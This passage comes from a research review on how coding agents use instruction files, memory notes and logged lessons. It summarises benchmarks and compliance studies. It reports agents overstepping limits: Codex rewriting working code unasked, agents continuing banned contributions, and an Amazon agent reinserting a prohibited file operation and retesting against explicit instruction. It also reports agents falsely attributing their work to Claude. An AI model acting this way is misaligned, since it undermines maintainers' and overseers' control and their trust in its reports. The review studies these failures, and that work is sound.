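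Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file required another. The agent had to add a feature, which meant choosing between the two four or five times. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as whether to use print or logging. Each kind appeared in both directions, with the code using print in some projects and logging in others, so that a model's own preferences would not favour either the code or the file. The feature request didn't mention conventions.

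Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project four times. In half of the runs, the user's personal instruction file contained one extra sentence, which instructed the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation and to list the conflicts in its final reply.

| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that matched the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed all tests |
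|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 63 of 80 |
| Codex | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 86.4% of Claude Code's choices and 93.9% of Codex's matched the outdated file. In one reply, Claude Code noticed the conflict but treated the code as wrong, listing four existing files that "go against CLAUDE.md". In 20 runs, Codex went further and changed working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

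Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already seen the same tendency in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. When a written standard and the existing code disagreed, their agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even where that meant writing worse code. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but Xu and Wu's larger experiment supports the result.

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to how the text reaches the model. The harness puts the instruction file in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. An outdated line in the file therefore outranks the code that contradicts it.

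This is plausible, but the extra sentence is a weak test of it. The sentence explicitly tells the agent how to handle this conflict, and an agent that follows instructions would obey it under almost any explanation. A better test would move the outdated line from the instruction file to a document that the agent opens with a tool.

Whether the agents made a mistake is also debatable. A team may write down a new rule before updating its old code, and then an agent should follow the file. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was outdated. If the code is outdated instead, an agent that follows their sentence would copy conventions that the team wants to abandon. Codex's rewrites are harder to defend, since nobody had asked for them and they usually broke the project's tests.

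### Old solutions applied to new tasks

A note can also be correct about the past but wrong for the current task. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the histories of real software projects. It pairs 555 tasks from two existing benchmarks with 4,869 earlier changes to the same projects. Engineers checked how useful each earlier change would be for the later task, and reviewers removed any that gave away the solution.

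The agent first works through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system takes notes. The researchers then freeze the notes, and the agent attempts the main task three times. The main experiments used five memory systems and one agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on Python projects only. Chen and colleagues also blocked websites that might contain the answers. With open web access, the agent had solved 93% of the tasks without any memory, often by finding the published fix, compared with 73% after the block.

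To separate gains from losses, they compared every run without memory to every run with it. If the agent solves task i in k_i of three runs without memory and m_i of three runs with memory, there are nine pairs of runs, and over N tasks

Rescue = (1/9N) Σ (3 − k_i) m_i

Harm = (1/9N) Σ k_i (3 − m_i)

Rescue is the share of pairs in which only the run with memory succeeds, and Harm is the share in which only the run without memory succeeds. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory and up to 42.6% with it. Rescue was between 9.9% and 13.2%, and Harm between 4.8% and 9.9%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, it scored 94.0% without memory. With notes from related tasks only, the five systems averaged 94.9%. The average fell to 93.5% when the history also included unrelated tasks, a difference of less than one task.

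Harm alone doesn't show that memory hurt the agent, because some Harm is expected by luck. If the chance of solving a task is p with or without memory, the expected Harm is p(1 − p), which is 25% for a task that the agent solves half the time. Chen and colleagues therefore read the records of individual failures on the 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. In 115 of these failures, a note had visibly shaped the decision or edit that went wrong. The agent made 3,420 attempts at these tasks (five systems, three kinds of history and three runs per task), so this happened in about 3% of attempts.

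They sorted the failures into four overlapping groups. The examples here are invented.

| Failure mode | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | Adopts a note whose assumptions don't hold for this task | The note recommends `make clean`, but the task concerns an old release in which `make clean` also deletes the generated files |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or stage | An old fix added a check for missing dates when the program saves a record. The agent adds another check there, but this time the dates go missing when the program loads a record |
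| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution beyond what the task needs | An old fix removed spaces from usernames. Asked to do the same for email addresses, the agent also removes them from street addresses |
| Failure to revise | Keeps to an old solution despite evidence against it | The agent reuses an old fix, a test fails, and it keeps adjusting the fix instead of looking for another cause |

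Misapplied transfer was the most common error, often occurring after the agent had found the right files. Failure to revise was the least common. Compatibility mismatch was most frequent when the history contained only related tasks, so choosing more relevant notes would not remove the problem.

### Facts that reverse

If outdated notes do enough damage, an agent would be better off with no notes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with streams of 160 tasks in which the right answer changes partway through. In one test, the tool that works at first stops working without notice, and a different tool becomes the right choice. An append-only memory keeps every note, so it continues to supply the outdated one. The table gives success rates in the reversed phase, after the right answer has changed.

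| Test | No memory | Append-only memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real tools and files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

TEPA is the researchers' own system. It files each note under a key, such as a kind of task, and counts how often later evidence has supported the note (s) or contradicted it (f). Its estimate that the note still holds is

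q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Once a note has at least five observations, TEPA retires it if q falls below 0.3. Under this rule alone, a note with ten successes would need 25 failures in a row before TEPA dropped it, so TEPA also retires a note when its recent success rate falls below 34%. It archives retired notes and can bring them back if the old answer becomes right again. In a phase of 40 tasks, a score of 95% means that TEPA failed about twice before it switched.

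In these tests, however, the agent was a fixed program and not a language model. Zhou and colleagues show that append-only memory does worse than none when

ξη > b

where ξ is the chance that an outdated note reaches the agent, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of any notes that are still right. In their simulation, the program's rules determine η. For a language model, η is exactly what researchers need to measure. The low scores show what outdated notes would do to an agent that trusts them, and they are not evidence that real agents do.

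In the only test in *TEPA* with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It got 58.3% right with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA, and a simple store that overwrites old values did just as well as TEPA. The test had no run without memory. According to *CMI-Mem* (2026), its expected answers are deliberately made up, so a model with no memory would probably have scored close to zero, and append-only memory, even with its outdated facts, was almost certainly better than none.

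*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a model's answers with and without memory. An older model, Qwen2.5, answered 19 of 100 questions correctly with no history and 37 with the full history, which included outdated facts. With the history, it still got every question right that it had answered correctly without it. When it received only the current statement, it got 97 right, though with a different prompt. The memory therefore helped even with outdated facts in it, but they removed most of the possible benefit. Outdated procedures may be riskier than outdated facts. *When Nothing Announces the Change* cites another benchmark, WK-Drift, as evidence that they can lead to worse results than no memory.

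Replacing the old value with the new one is not always right. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between notes:

- In a dynamic conflict, a true update replaces an earlier fact, as when a user moves from Lyon to Lille.
- In a static conflict, a later statement is false and should not replace a stable fact, as when a user with a nut allergy mentions in passing having no allergies.
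- In a conditional conflict, both notes are right in different circumstances, as when a user prefers trains for work and driving for holidays.

A store that always overwrites handles the move correctly but loses the allergy and one of the two travel preferences. A store that never overwrites keeps everything, but Mishra and Mishra found that its search returns old and new values together, so the agent has to choose between them.

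Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems on long simulated conversations and found that their strengths varied with the kind of conflict between statements. The systems did worse when the history was longer, when the conflicting statements were further apart, and when the question referred to the fact indirectly. Some failures happened because the system never retrieved the right note, and others because the model had the note but used it poorly. Correct answers and correct retrieval didn't reliably occur together, so scoring only the answers would misjudge some systems.

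New information may also invalidate an old note without mentioning the note's subject. If an agent has noted that a user always cycles to work, and the user then reports a broken leg, the agent should stop suggesting bike routes. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models draw such inferences. A system that only compares notes stored under the same key would miss them.

### Lessons that come with their evidence

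An agent usually receives a lesson without the record of the attempt that produced it, so it can't check whether the lesson is true. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged, and judged why. It attributed 184 of the failures (52%) to a note that the agent had followed.

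| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 | A rule claimed that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The agent turned on the lamp and stopped without picking up the vase |
| The note was right but didn't apply | 41 | A note about answering requests for information led the agent to send a text message that nobody wanted |
| The agent misread the note | 45 | A note allowed one change to the items in an order. The agent concluded that it could change the address repeatedly |
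| The agent followed a less suitable note | 28 | The agent followed a rule about searching contacts, overlooked one about reading every page of results, and missed one of six friends |
| No link to any note | 171 | The agent added money to an account before making a payment, which no note had suggested |

The lamp rule conflicts with the record of the earlier run it was based on. In that run, an object lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the object.

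Lee and colleagues built a memory system, WikiTrace, that lets the agent make such checks. Each lesson contains advice and the conditions in which it applies, with links to a short account of why the original attempt succeeded or failed and to the full record. The system never merges or rewrites lessons. The agent starts each new task with all the lessons in its context window. Lee and colleagues prompt it to open the full record when a lesson lacks a needed detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

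With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. On tasks that the agent normally solves without memory, 6.5% of attempts failed with the lessons alone and 4.5% failed with WikiTrace. The judge traced 26 of these failures to a wrong or inapplicable note with the lessons alone, and 13 with WikiTrace. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task.

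For comparison, an agent with no memory failed 9.7% of these attempts when the researchers ran it again. Agents given only the lessons failed less often, so good notes prevented more failures than bad notes caused. The older memory systems that Lee and colleagues tested had regression rates about the same as the rerun's or higher.

It is less clear how much of WikiTrace's advantage comes from the evidence itself, because the agents with lessons alone lacked both the records and the prompt to check them. WikiTrace also scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher in runs where the agent never opened a record, and in those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The prompt may have made the agent more selective. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they told GPT-5.4 to treat its degraded puzzle notes as tentative hints. A fair test of the records would give the same warning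 to an agent that can't open them. The effect of the stated conditions is also untested, because both groups of agents received them.

Reading the records seemed to help in some cases. In 43% of the runs where the agent opened a record, the contents changed its plan. WikiTrace beat the lessons alone by 10.4 points when the agent opened a record after running into a problem or doubting a lesson, and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

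### Ignoring notes and trusting them too much

These findings seem to contradict the experiments with scrambled lessons, in which agents did about as well when their lessons were meaningless. The results differ partly because most of those experiments looked only at success rates. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code passed all the tests in every run, with or without the extra sentence, but the share of its choices that matched the code rose from 7.5% to 94.4% when the sentence was included. Its success rate alone would have suggested that it ignored the sentence.

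Researchers also start from different sets of cases. Chen and colleagues searched failures for notes that had misled the agent. They found 115 cases in thousands of attempts, and an agent could leave most of its notes unused and still produce that many. This way of selecting cases can't explain the results for instruction files, though, because Xu and Wu counted every choice.

The notes and tasks differed too.

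| Experiment | The note | What the model already knew | Evidence against the note | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled lessons | Mostly general lessons | Often enough to do the task | Varied by task | Success usually changed little |
| Removed or renamed functions | A specific fact | A strong habit | None | Small models mostly kept their habit |
| Outdated instruction files | Specific rules | Both conventions | Existing code, but no error | Agents followed about 90% of the rules |
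| *MemDev-Bench* | Facts and solutions from earlier tasks | How to solve the task | Sometimes a failed test | Notes misled the agent in about 3% of attempts |

Agents may follow specific notes and neglect vague ones, but none of these experiments tested this by giving the same agent a specific and a vague version of one note and then altering each. A specific note like "Report warnings and status messages with print()" leaves little room for interpretation, whereas a vague one like "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal" hardly excludes anything. There are also exceptions, such as the WebShop experiment, where agents followed vague advice to keep turning pages and did worse as a result.

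The idea that agents treat facts differently from general lessons is also conjecture. Facts tend to be specific and lessons general, so the existing studies can't separate the effect of being a fact from the effect of being specific. Instruction files make facts and lessons even harder to separate, because a line about `print`, for example, is both a rule for the agent and a claim about the code.

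Researchers have tested the effect of a model's existing knowledge mostly with single questions. In those tests, models gave up famous facts less readily than obscure ones, particularly after stating their own answer. In Xu and Wu's projects, the file specified each option about half the time. Even if agents always followed the file when it matched their own preference, they must have followed it about 80% of the time when it didn't. Preferences about coding style therefore gave little protection against an outdated rule. The exceptions were the choices about how to store money and configuration settings, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. The model may have had a stronger preference about money because storing it as floating-point numbers can cause rounding errors, but Xu and Wu did not test that explanation.

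How agents respond to evidence that a note is wrong is mostly untested. The existing code contradicted the instruction file, but using print caused no error, so the agents could obey the file and still complete the task. In *MemDev-Bench*, agents sometimes kept using an old fix after evidence contradicted it, though this was the rarest kind of failure. WikiTrace's lead was larger after a problem, which suggests that errors make agents more willing to question a lesson. However, the agents chose when to open the records, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

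Presenting a note as an instruction can't be the whole explanation either, because ExpeL also puts its lessons with the task instructions, and scrambling them usually made little difference. An experiment could separate these influences by putting the same outdated rule either in the instruction file or in a document that agents open with a tool, and by having half of the projects include a test that fails if the agent follows the rule.

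## What deployed coding agents do with their instruction files and logs

A public project's history keeps every version of instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, along with a coding agent's commits (saved sets of changes to the code). Researchers can therefore compare the rules an agent had with the code it wrote, without giving it a test. On average, agents seem to follow a checkable rule in an always-loaded file somewhat more than half the time. Experiments on real projects suggest that they almost never open a rule file that doesn't load automatically.

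Because a project's history doesn't show what happened during a session, the best evidence comes from repeated runs of one agent under controlled conditions and from an Amazon team's account of a twelve-week project.

### Turning instructions into scripts

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues matched instruction files with commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The files came from *Agent READMEs* (2025), a collection of 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories. Because developers edit these files, the researchers linked each commit to the version in force at the time. The final data covered 621 versions and 6,541 commits in 268 repositories.

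A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were stated explicitly in the file, that an agent could carry out, and that would leave a trace in the changed files if followed. The last requirement removed many rules about how to work. An instruction to run the linter, which checks code style, would fail it, and so would a warning against `make clean-all`, because a commit doesn't show which commands an agent ran. The results are therefore mostly about how agents write code, tests and documentation.

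Each remaining instruction then went through four steps:

1. A second model wrote ten scripts, each meant to decide whether a commit follows the instruction.
2. The same model invented ten pairs of commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it.
3. The researchers accepted a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on at least 60% of those pairs.
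4. They ran the accepted script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file.

If a file requires method names in camelCase, for example, the script checks the method names in the files that the commit changed.

This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one commit. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions had rates close to that average.

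| Commits in which agents followed the instruction | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,116 | 54.4% |
| Some | 171 | 8.3% |
| None | 766 | 37.3% |

### Why so few instructions fall in between

Part of this split comes from having little data. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and 540 applied to only one, so those 540 could only score 0% or 100%. If agents had a 60% chance of following an instruction on each commit, an instruction with three commits would still score 0% or 100% in 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³), and one with five commits would in about 9%.

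Voria and colleagues repeated the analysis without the instructions that had the fewest commits. Of the 1,144 instructions with at least three commits, 87.3% were still at 0% or 100%, as were 86.2% of the 819 with at least five. By chance alone, fewer than one in ten would be at either extreme, so a shortage of commits explains little of the split.

Faulty scripts could explain more of it, and extra commits don't help because a faulty script tends to make the same mistake every time. The researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that 67 worked correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which would make agents appear never to follow the instruction. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62% of all accepted scripts approved a commit that contained nothing relevant. The researchers tried to exclude such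 commits by file type, but some probably remained and counted as compliance.

The scripts also check whole files, not just the lines the agent changed. If an old method has the wrong kind of name, every commit that touches its file fails until somebody renames the method, even if all the agent's own names are correct.

We also don't know what the agents would have done without the files. An agent that writes camelCase names may be following an instruction or just the usual style of the language. There is some evidence that the files matter. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues examined 160 edits to rule files and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. But developers often add a rule just after an agent has done something wrong, and an unusually bad stretch tends to improve even without a new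 rule.

Copilot followed instructions more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). Its lead over Claude Code held up when the researchers kept only instructions with more data. But the three agents' files contain different mixes of rules, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the agents themselves. Agents also followed rules about code (63.6%) more often than rules about testing (49.2%), the only difference between kinds of instruction that held up.

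### One rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that no agent would follow by accident, so that default habits could not be mistaken for compliance. A CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit, and a script checked each function. None of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the file had the comment. When the file was present, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study's main model, added the comment to about 63% of its functions on the main test project.

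The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, two projects and five tasks. McMillan varied four features of the files.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
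| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Length, contradiction, position and the number of files had no detectable effect. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis favored no effect by a factor of about ten to twenty. The evidence is weaker for position and the number of files, where the data rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

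The agent followed the `// @tracked` rule no less reliably in a 500-line file, despite Anthropic's 200-line guideline, though a file of several thousand lines might still reduce compliance. Adding a contradicting rule to keep comments out of function bodies, in an AGENTS.md that Claude Code also loaded, made no difference. This may be because that rule was a general preference about clean code, while the `// @tracked` rule was an exact command. McMillan didn't vary the wording of either rule.

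The task mattered far more. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button, but to 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar. Only the sidebar task was mainly about changing existing code, and the functions in that code had no such comments. This may explain the lower rate, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to show that it does.

Sonnet 4.6 left out the comment at least once in 756 of its 1,150 sessions on the main project. A script that required the comment on every function in a commit would have passed only 34% of the sessions, although the agent followed the rule about 63% of the time. Agents may likewise have usually followed some instructions that they never seemed to follow in public repositories, but left something out at least once in each commit.

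### How compliance changes during a session

Agents became less likely to add the comment as they wrote more functions. On average, each additional function lowered the odds by about 5.6%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a fall of 5.6% in the odds is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points. If the starting chance is p₀, the chance after n more functions is

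pₙ = p₀ × 0.944ⁿ / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × 0.944ⁿ)

An agent that starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1. One more function lowers the odds to about 8.5 to 1, or a chance of 89.5%. Ten more functions lower the chance to 83.5%, and twenty lower it to 74.0%. The larger tasks averaged 15 to 18 functions, so the decline is noticeable within a single session.

The actual decline was less steady and differed greatly between tasks. The last column below applies each task's average change to the same 90% starting point.

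| Task | Change in odds per function | Calculated chance after ten more functions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a login system | +0.5%, no clear trend | 90.4% |
| Reorganising the sidebar | −4.5% | 85.0% |
| Building an analytics page | −16.9% | 58.6% |

For the login system, compliance fell early and then recovered, leaving the average flat. Much of the loss across all sessions happened early, since in sessions with an omission, the first one typically came at the fourth function. The apparent improvement near the end of long sessions came mainly from agents writing more page and layout files, where they followed the rule throughout. In the analytics page's component files, the share of functions with the required comment fell from 98% among the first three to 14% after the fifteenth.

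McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it only when examining the results, so it needs independent replication. Results on the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6 went in the same direction. The order of the functions could also explain the decline, because the agent chose that order itself. If it tended to write small helper functions last and treated the audit comment as unnecessary for them, compliance would fall even if the agent attended to the rule as much as before.

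An agent that adds the comment to three functions but not the fourth has plainly received the rule and noticed it. After a first omission, agents still added the comment to 55.0% of functions, so they hadn't forgotten the rule altogether. In the 112 sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, 28% of the functions still lacked the comment. Knowing the rule evidently isn't enough for an agent to apply it sixteen times in a row, which is one reason developers have tried reminders during a run.

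Each of these sessions began with a single request and ran without further user help. A working session may last for hours and include compaction, which could remove the rule or reintroduce it. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, added the comment to about 82% of its functions, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code that turned on extended reasoning by default, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

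### Files that agents never open

In these studies, the harness was supposed to load the file, but many projects also keep rules in files that an agent has to open for itself. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents open these files. Open-source maintainers have received large numbers of AI-generated contributions, and many have responded with rules. Some ban such contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a step to a human. The rules may be in AGENTS.md, in CONTRIBUTING.md, or in the template for a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

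The researchers gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 repositories. Each agent had to fix the problem and prepare a pull request, and nobody mentioned the rules. Before the main experiments, the researchers settled and registered the prompts, scoring and analysis plan so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

In projects where the rule was not already in an always-loaded file, agents opened the file containing it in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). They broke the rule in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file, so the rule could not have influenced them.

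Some agents followed the rules without reading them. Codex ran the required checks in 92% of runs with GPT-5.5 but in only 4% with the older GPT-5.3-Codex. Since the agents almost never opened the rules, the difference reflects each model's default behavior. A project that looked only at pull requests from GPT-5.5 could wrongly conclude that its policy was working.

In *Recall or Recheck?*, strong agents almost always consulted their memory when a task needed past facts, but they could not have completed those tasks without looking something up. An agent can fix a bug without learning that the project wants AI use disclosed, so nothing in the work prompts it to search. It can also miss a warning about `make clean-all`, because a build error doesn't show that somebody once left a note about the usual repair.

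Neither study counted how often deployed agents open notes they wrote. Agents may do so more often when the harness adds an instruction to look, as Anthropic's memory tool does. Mentioning a file's location may not be enough. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) collected advice from 14 articles on writing instruction files. In one article, a practitioner warned, from experience rather than measurement, that Claude often ignores a document if the instruction file gives only its path, and advised explaining when and why to read it.

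Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents comply when they don't have to find the rule. They copied the rule word for word into AGENTS.md and made sure the file loaded. The table shows how often agents complied before and after this change.

| Agent | Discloses AI use | Runs required checks | Refuses banned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% → 77% | 42% → 42% | 0% → 0% |
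| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40% → 76% | 92% → 92% | 0% → 10% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% → 60% | 4% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% → 20% | 54% → 46% | 0% → 0% |

Each figure covers only 25 to 30 runs, so small differences mean little. Loading the rule clearly helped three of the four agents disclose their use of AI. It had no measurable effect on the required checks, even for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose results were close to the worst possible. Failing to open the file was therefore not the only obstacle for that agent.

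The scoring also counts some attempts to comply as violations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed the work as Claude, and the researchers counted these disclosures as violations because they were false.

The results on bans are harder to interpret because a maintainer's ban conflicts with the user's request to fix the issue, so an agent that carries on has followed one instruction over another. The agents also worked in isolated copies of the projects and submitted nothing. Yang and colleagues counted a finished commit and a written description as a submission, but in practice a person could still read the policy and decide not to send them. Even when a message quoted the ban and asked the agents to withdraw finished work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

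### When people write the rules

Developers write most of these files, although an agent can write the first draft. A command, usually called `/init`, has the agent inspect the project and summarise its structure and conventions. Some teams never revise that draft, according to dos Santos and colleagues.

Compliance rates for human-written instruction files don't account for failures that occur when an agent misdiagnoses what went wrong and records a wrong lesson. If agents follow their own lessons about as often as they follow a developer's rules, their lessons should prevent fewer mistakes, because some of those lessons will be wrong.

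But the two kinds of note overlap, because people also use instruction files to record lessons from an agent's failures. Anthropic recommends updating CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. In a survey by Cai and colleagues, described by Ghimire and Damian, developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding something the agent must not do.

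People also write rules for how they want the code to be. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others, and confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day each rule was written. Nearly all 33 stayed broken. The code had never followed these rules, so this is a different problem from an outdated file. Judging an agent by the final state of a file, as the scripts in the repository study do, is also risky, because the agent may be blamed for a violation that was there before the rule.

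Counting only new violations gives a much lower figure. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits and found new violations in 0.29% of those that showed signs of an agent's help and 0.16% of the others. There were only 14 new violations in total, so the difference could be chance. The low rate also doesn't prove that agents obey the rules, because in most commits they have no reason to add a forbidden import.

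### Twelve weeks of experiments at Amazon

An agent that runs for weeks has many more chances to repeat a mistake than one that fixes a single bug. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, used on Amazon's book recommendations. In the AutoResearch method, a language model edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change if the score improves. A file named program.md holds the agent's instructions and the findings so far.

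The team ran more than 220 experiments in two systems. One learned which books customers tend to buy together, and each of its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. The other sorted books into groups, and each of its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one processor.

In the book-sorting system, training for 100 epochs, or 100 passes through the training data, made the model overfit: it matched the training data closely but did worse on new data. The file program.md, which a researcher maintained between runs, contained the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test." The agent still tried 100 epochs at least six times across several runs, and each attempt failed.

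This note was correct and specific, unlike the summaries in *LongPuzzleBench*, so a bad lesson can't explain these repeats. Chandran and colleagues report that the agent justified such repeats by arguing that the context was different this time, which suggests it had noticed the warning and chosen not to follow it.

The agent had some reason to recheck the old result, because the team had since enlarged the data and changed what the model learned from, and both can change the best number of epochs. But the instruction ruled out another test, and the agent should at least have reconsidered its reasoning after the second or third failure.

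The team calls the problem "agent memory decay" and also saw it in the slower system, where the agent spent about five experiments on configurations already recorded as failures. At 9 to 19 hours each, these repeats took about 45 to 95 hours of computing. They may have a different cause, because the agent received only the most recent summaries in full and an older failure could have dropped out of its context window.

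In another incident, the agent put the same prohibited file operation back into its program six times in four experiments. A second agent, assigned to review the programs in the same campaign, returned 14 malformed messages in a row. If the first agent never received a readable objection, it had no correction to ignore. To an outside observer, however, all three incidents look like an agent repeating a known mistake.

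The report can't show how often agents disregard such warnings. The six repeats are at most about 4% of the more than 150 experiments, but calculating how often the agent ignored the warning would require counting every time it considered using 100 epochs, including the times it remembered the warning and chose something else. An experiment log shows repeated failures but usually doesn't show when an agent obeyed a warning, so it can't supply that count.

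The report can't show how much program.md helped, because Chandran and colleagues never ran the same project without the file. They believe it made repeats less frequent, and several design choices from early runs carried over into all the later ones. The report also covers only two systems, both from one company and both dealing with book recommendations. The team chose which incidents to describe, and would have had little reason to include a long run in which an agent simply followed its notes.

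## Trials of ways to make agents use their notes

A remedy that works can help show why an agent failed to use its notes. If an agent does better when reminded of a fact it has already seen, the problem wasn't in storing the fact. But this inference holds only if the reminder does nothing except repeat the fact. A reminder from a more capable model may also contain advice, and any interruption might make an agent more careful.

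The remedies described earlier either limit the damage from rewriting notes (Anti-Persistence and AMBER) or help agents question outdated ones (WikiTrace and the extra sentence from Xu and Wu). The remedies below try to give agents useful notes at the right time or make them act on those notes.

### Meta's proactive memory agent

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) studies agents that lose track of information within one long task. An agent may read a requirement and later break it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that has already failed. The researchers call this behavioral state decay. Information that should affect the agent's next decision no longer does, even though it may still be in the context window.

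Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which watches the acting agent and keeps a memory bank with three parts:

- a private record of progress and open problems, which the acting agent never sees;
- knowledge, such as requirements, file locations and verified facts;
- attempts and their outcomes, such as commands that failed.

At each step, the memory agent does two things in order:

B_t ~ π_edit(x, w_t, B_{t−1})

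i_t ~ π_intervene(x, w_t, B_t)

Here x is the task description, w_t is the last eight messages and B is the memory bank. The memory agent first saves or deletes entries in B, then produces i_t, which is either a short reminder or nothing. A reminder appears only in the acting agent's next call. The memory agent's instructions discourage general advice and limit reminders to cases where a remembered item is likely to affect the next decision.

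For example, suppose the acting agent breaks the build by running `make clean-all` early in a long session, and the memory agent records the failure. Much later, the acting agent gets an error caused by out-of-date files. The memory agent could then remind it of the earlier failure just before it chooses a command.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

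| Test | Acting model | Alone | With memory agent | Extra tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but a lookup had shown a regular membership. Without the memory agent, the acting agent paid compensation on the customer's word. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the acting agent to rely on verified records. Some reminders were less useful because they repeated what the acting agent already knew or presented a guess too confidently.

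### Which part of the system helps

Wu and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench with parts of the system removed, and with Mem0, an ordinary retrieved store.

| What the acting agent received | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks | Mean of the three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Reminders when needed | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
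| The whole bank at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 61.5% |
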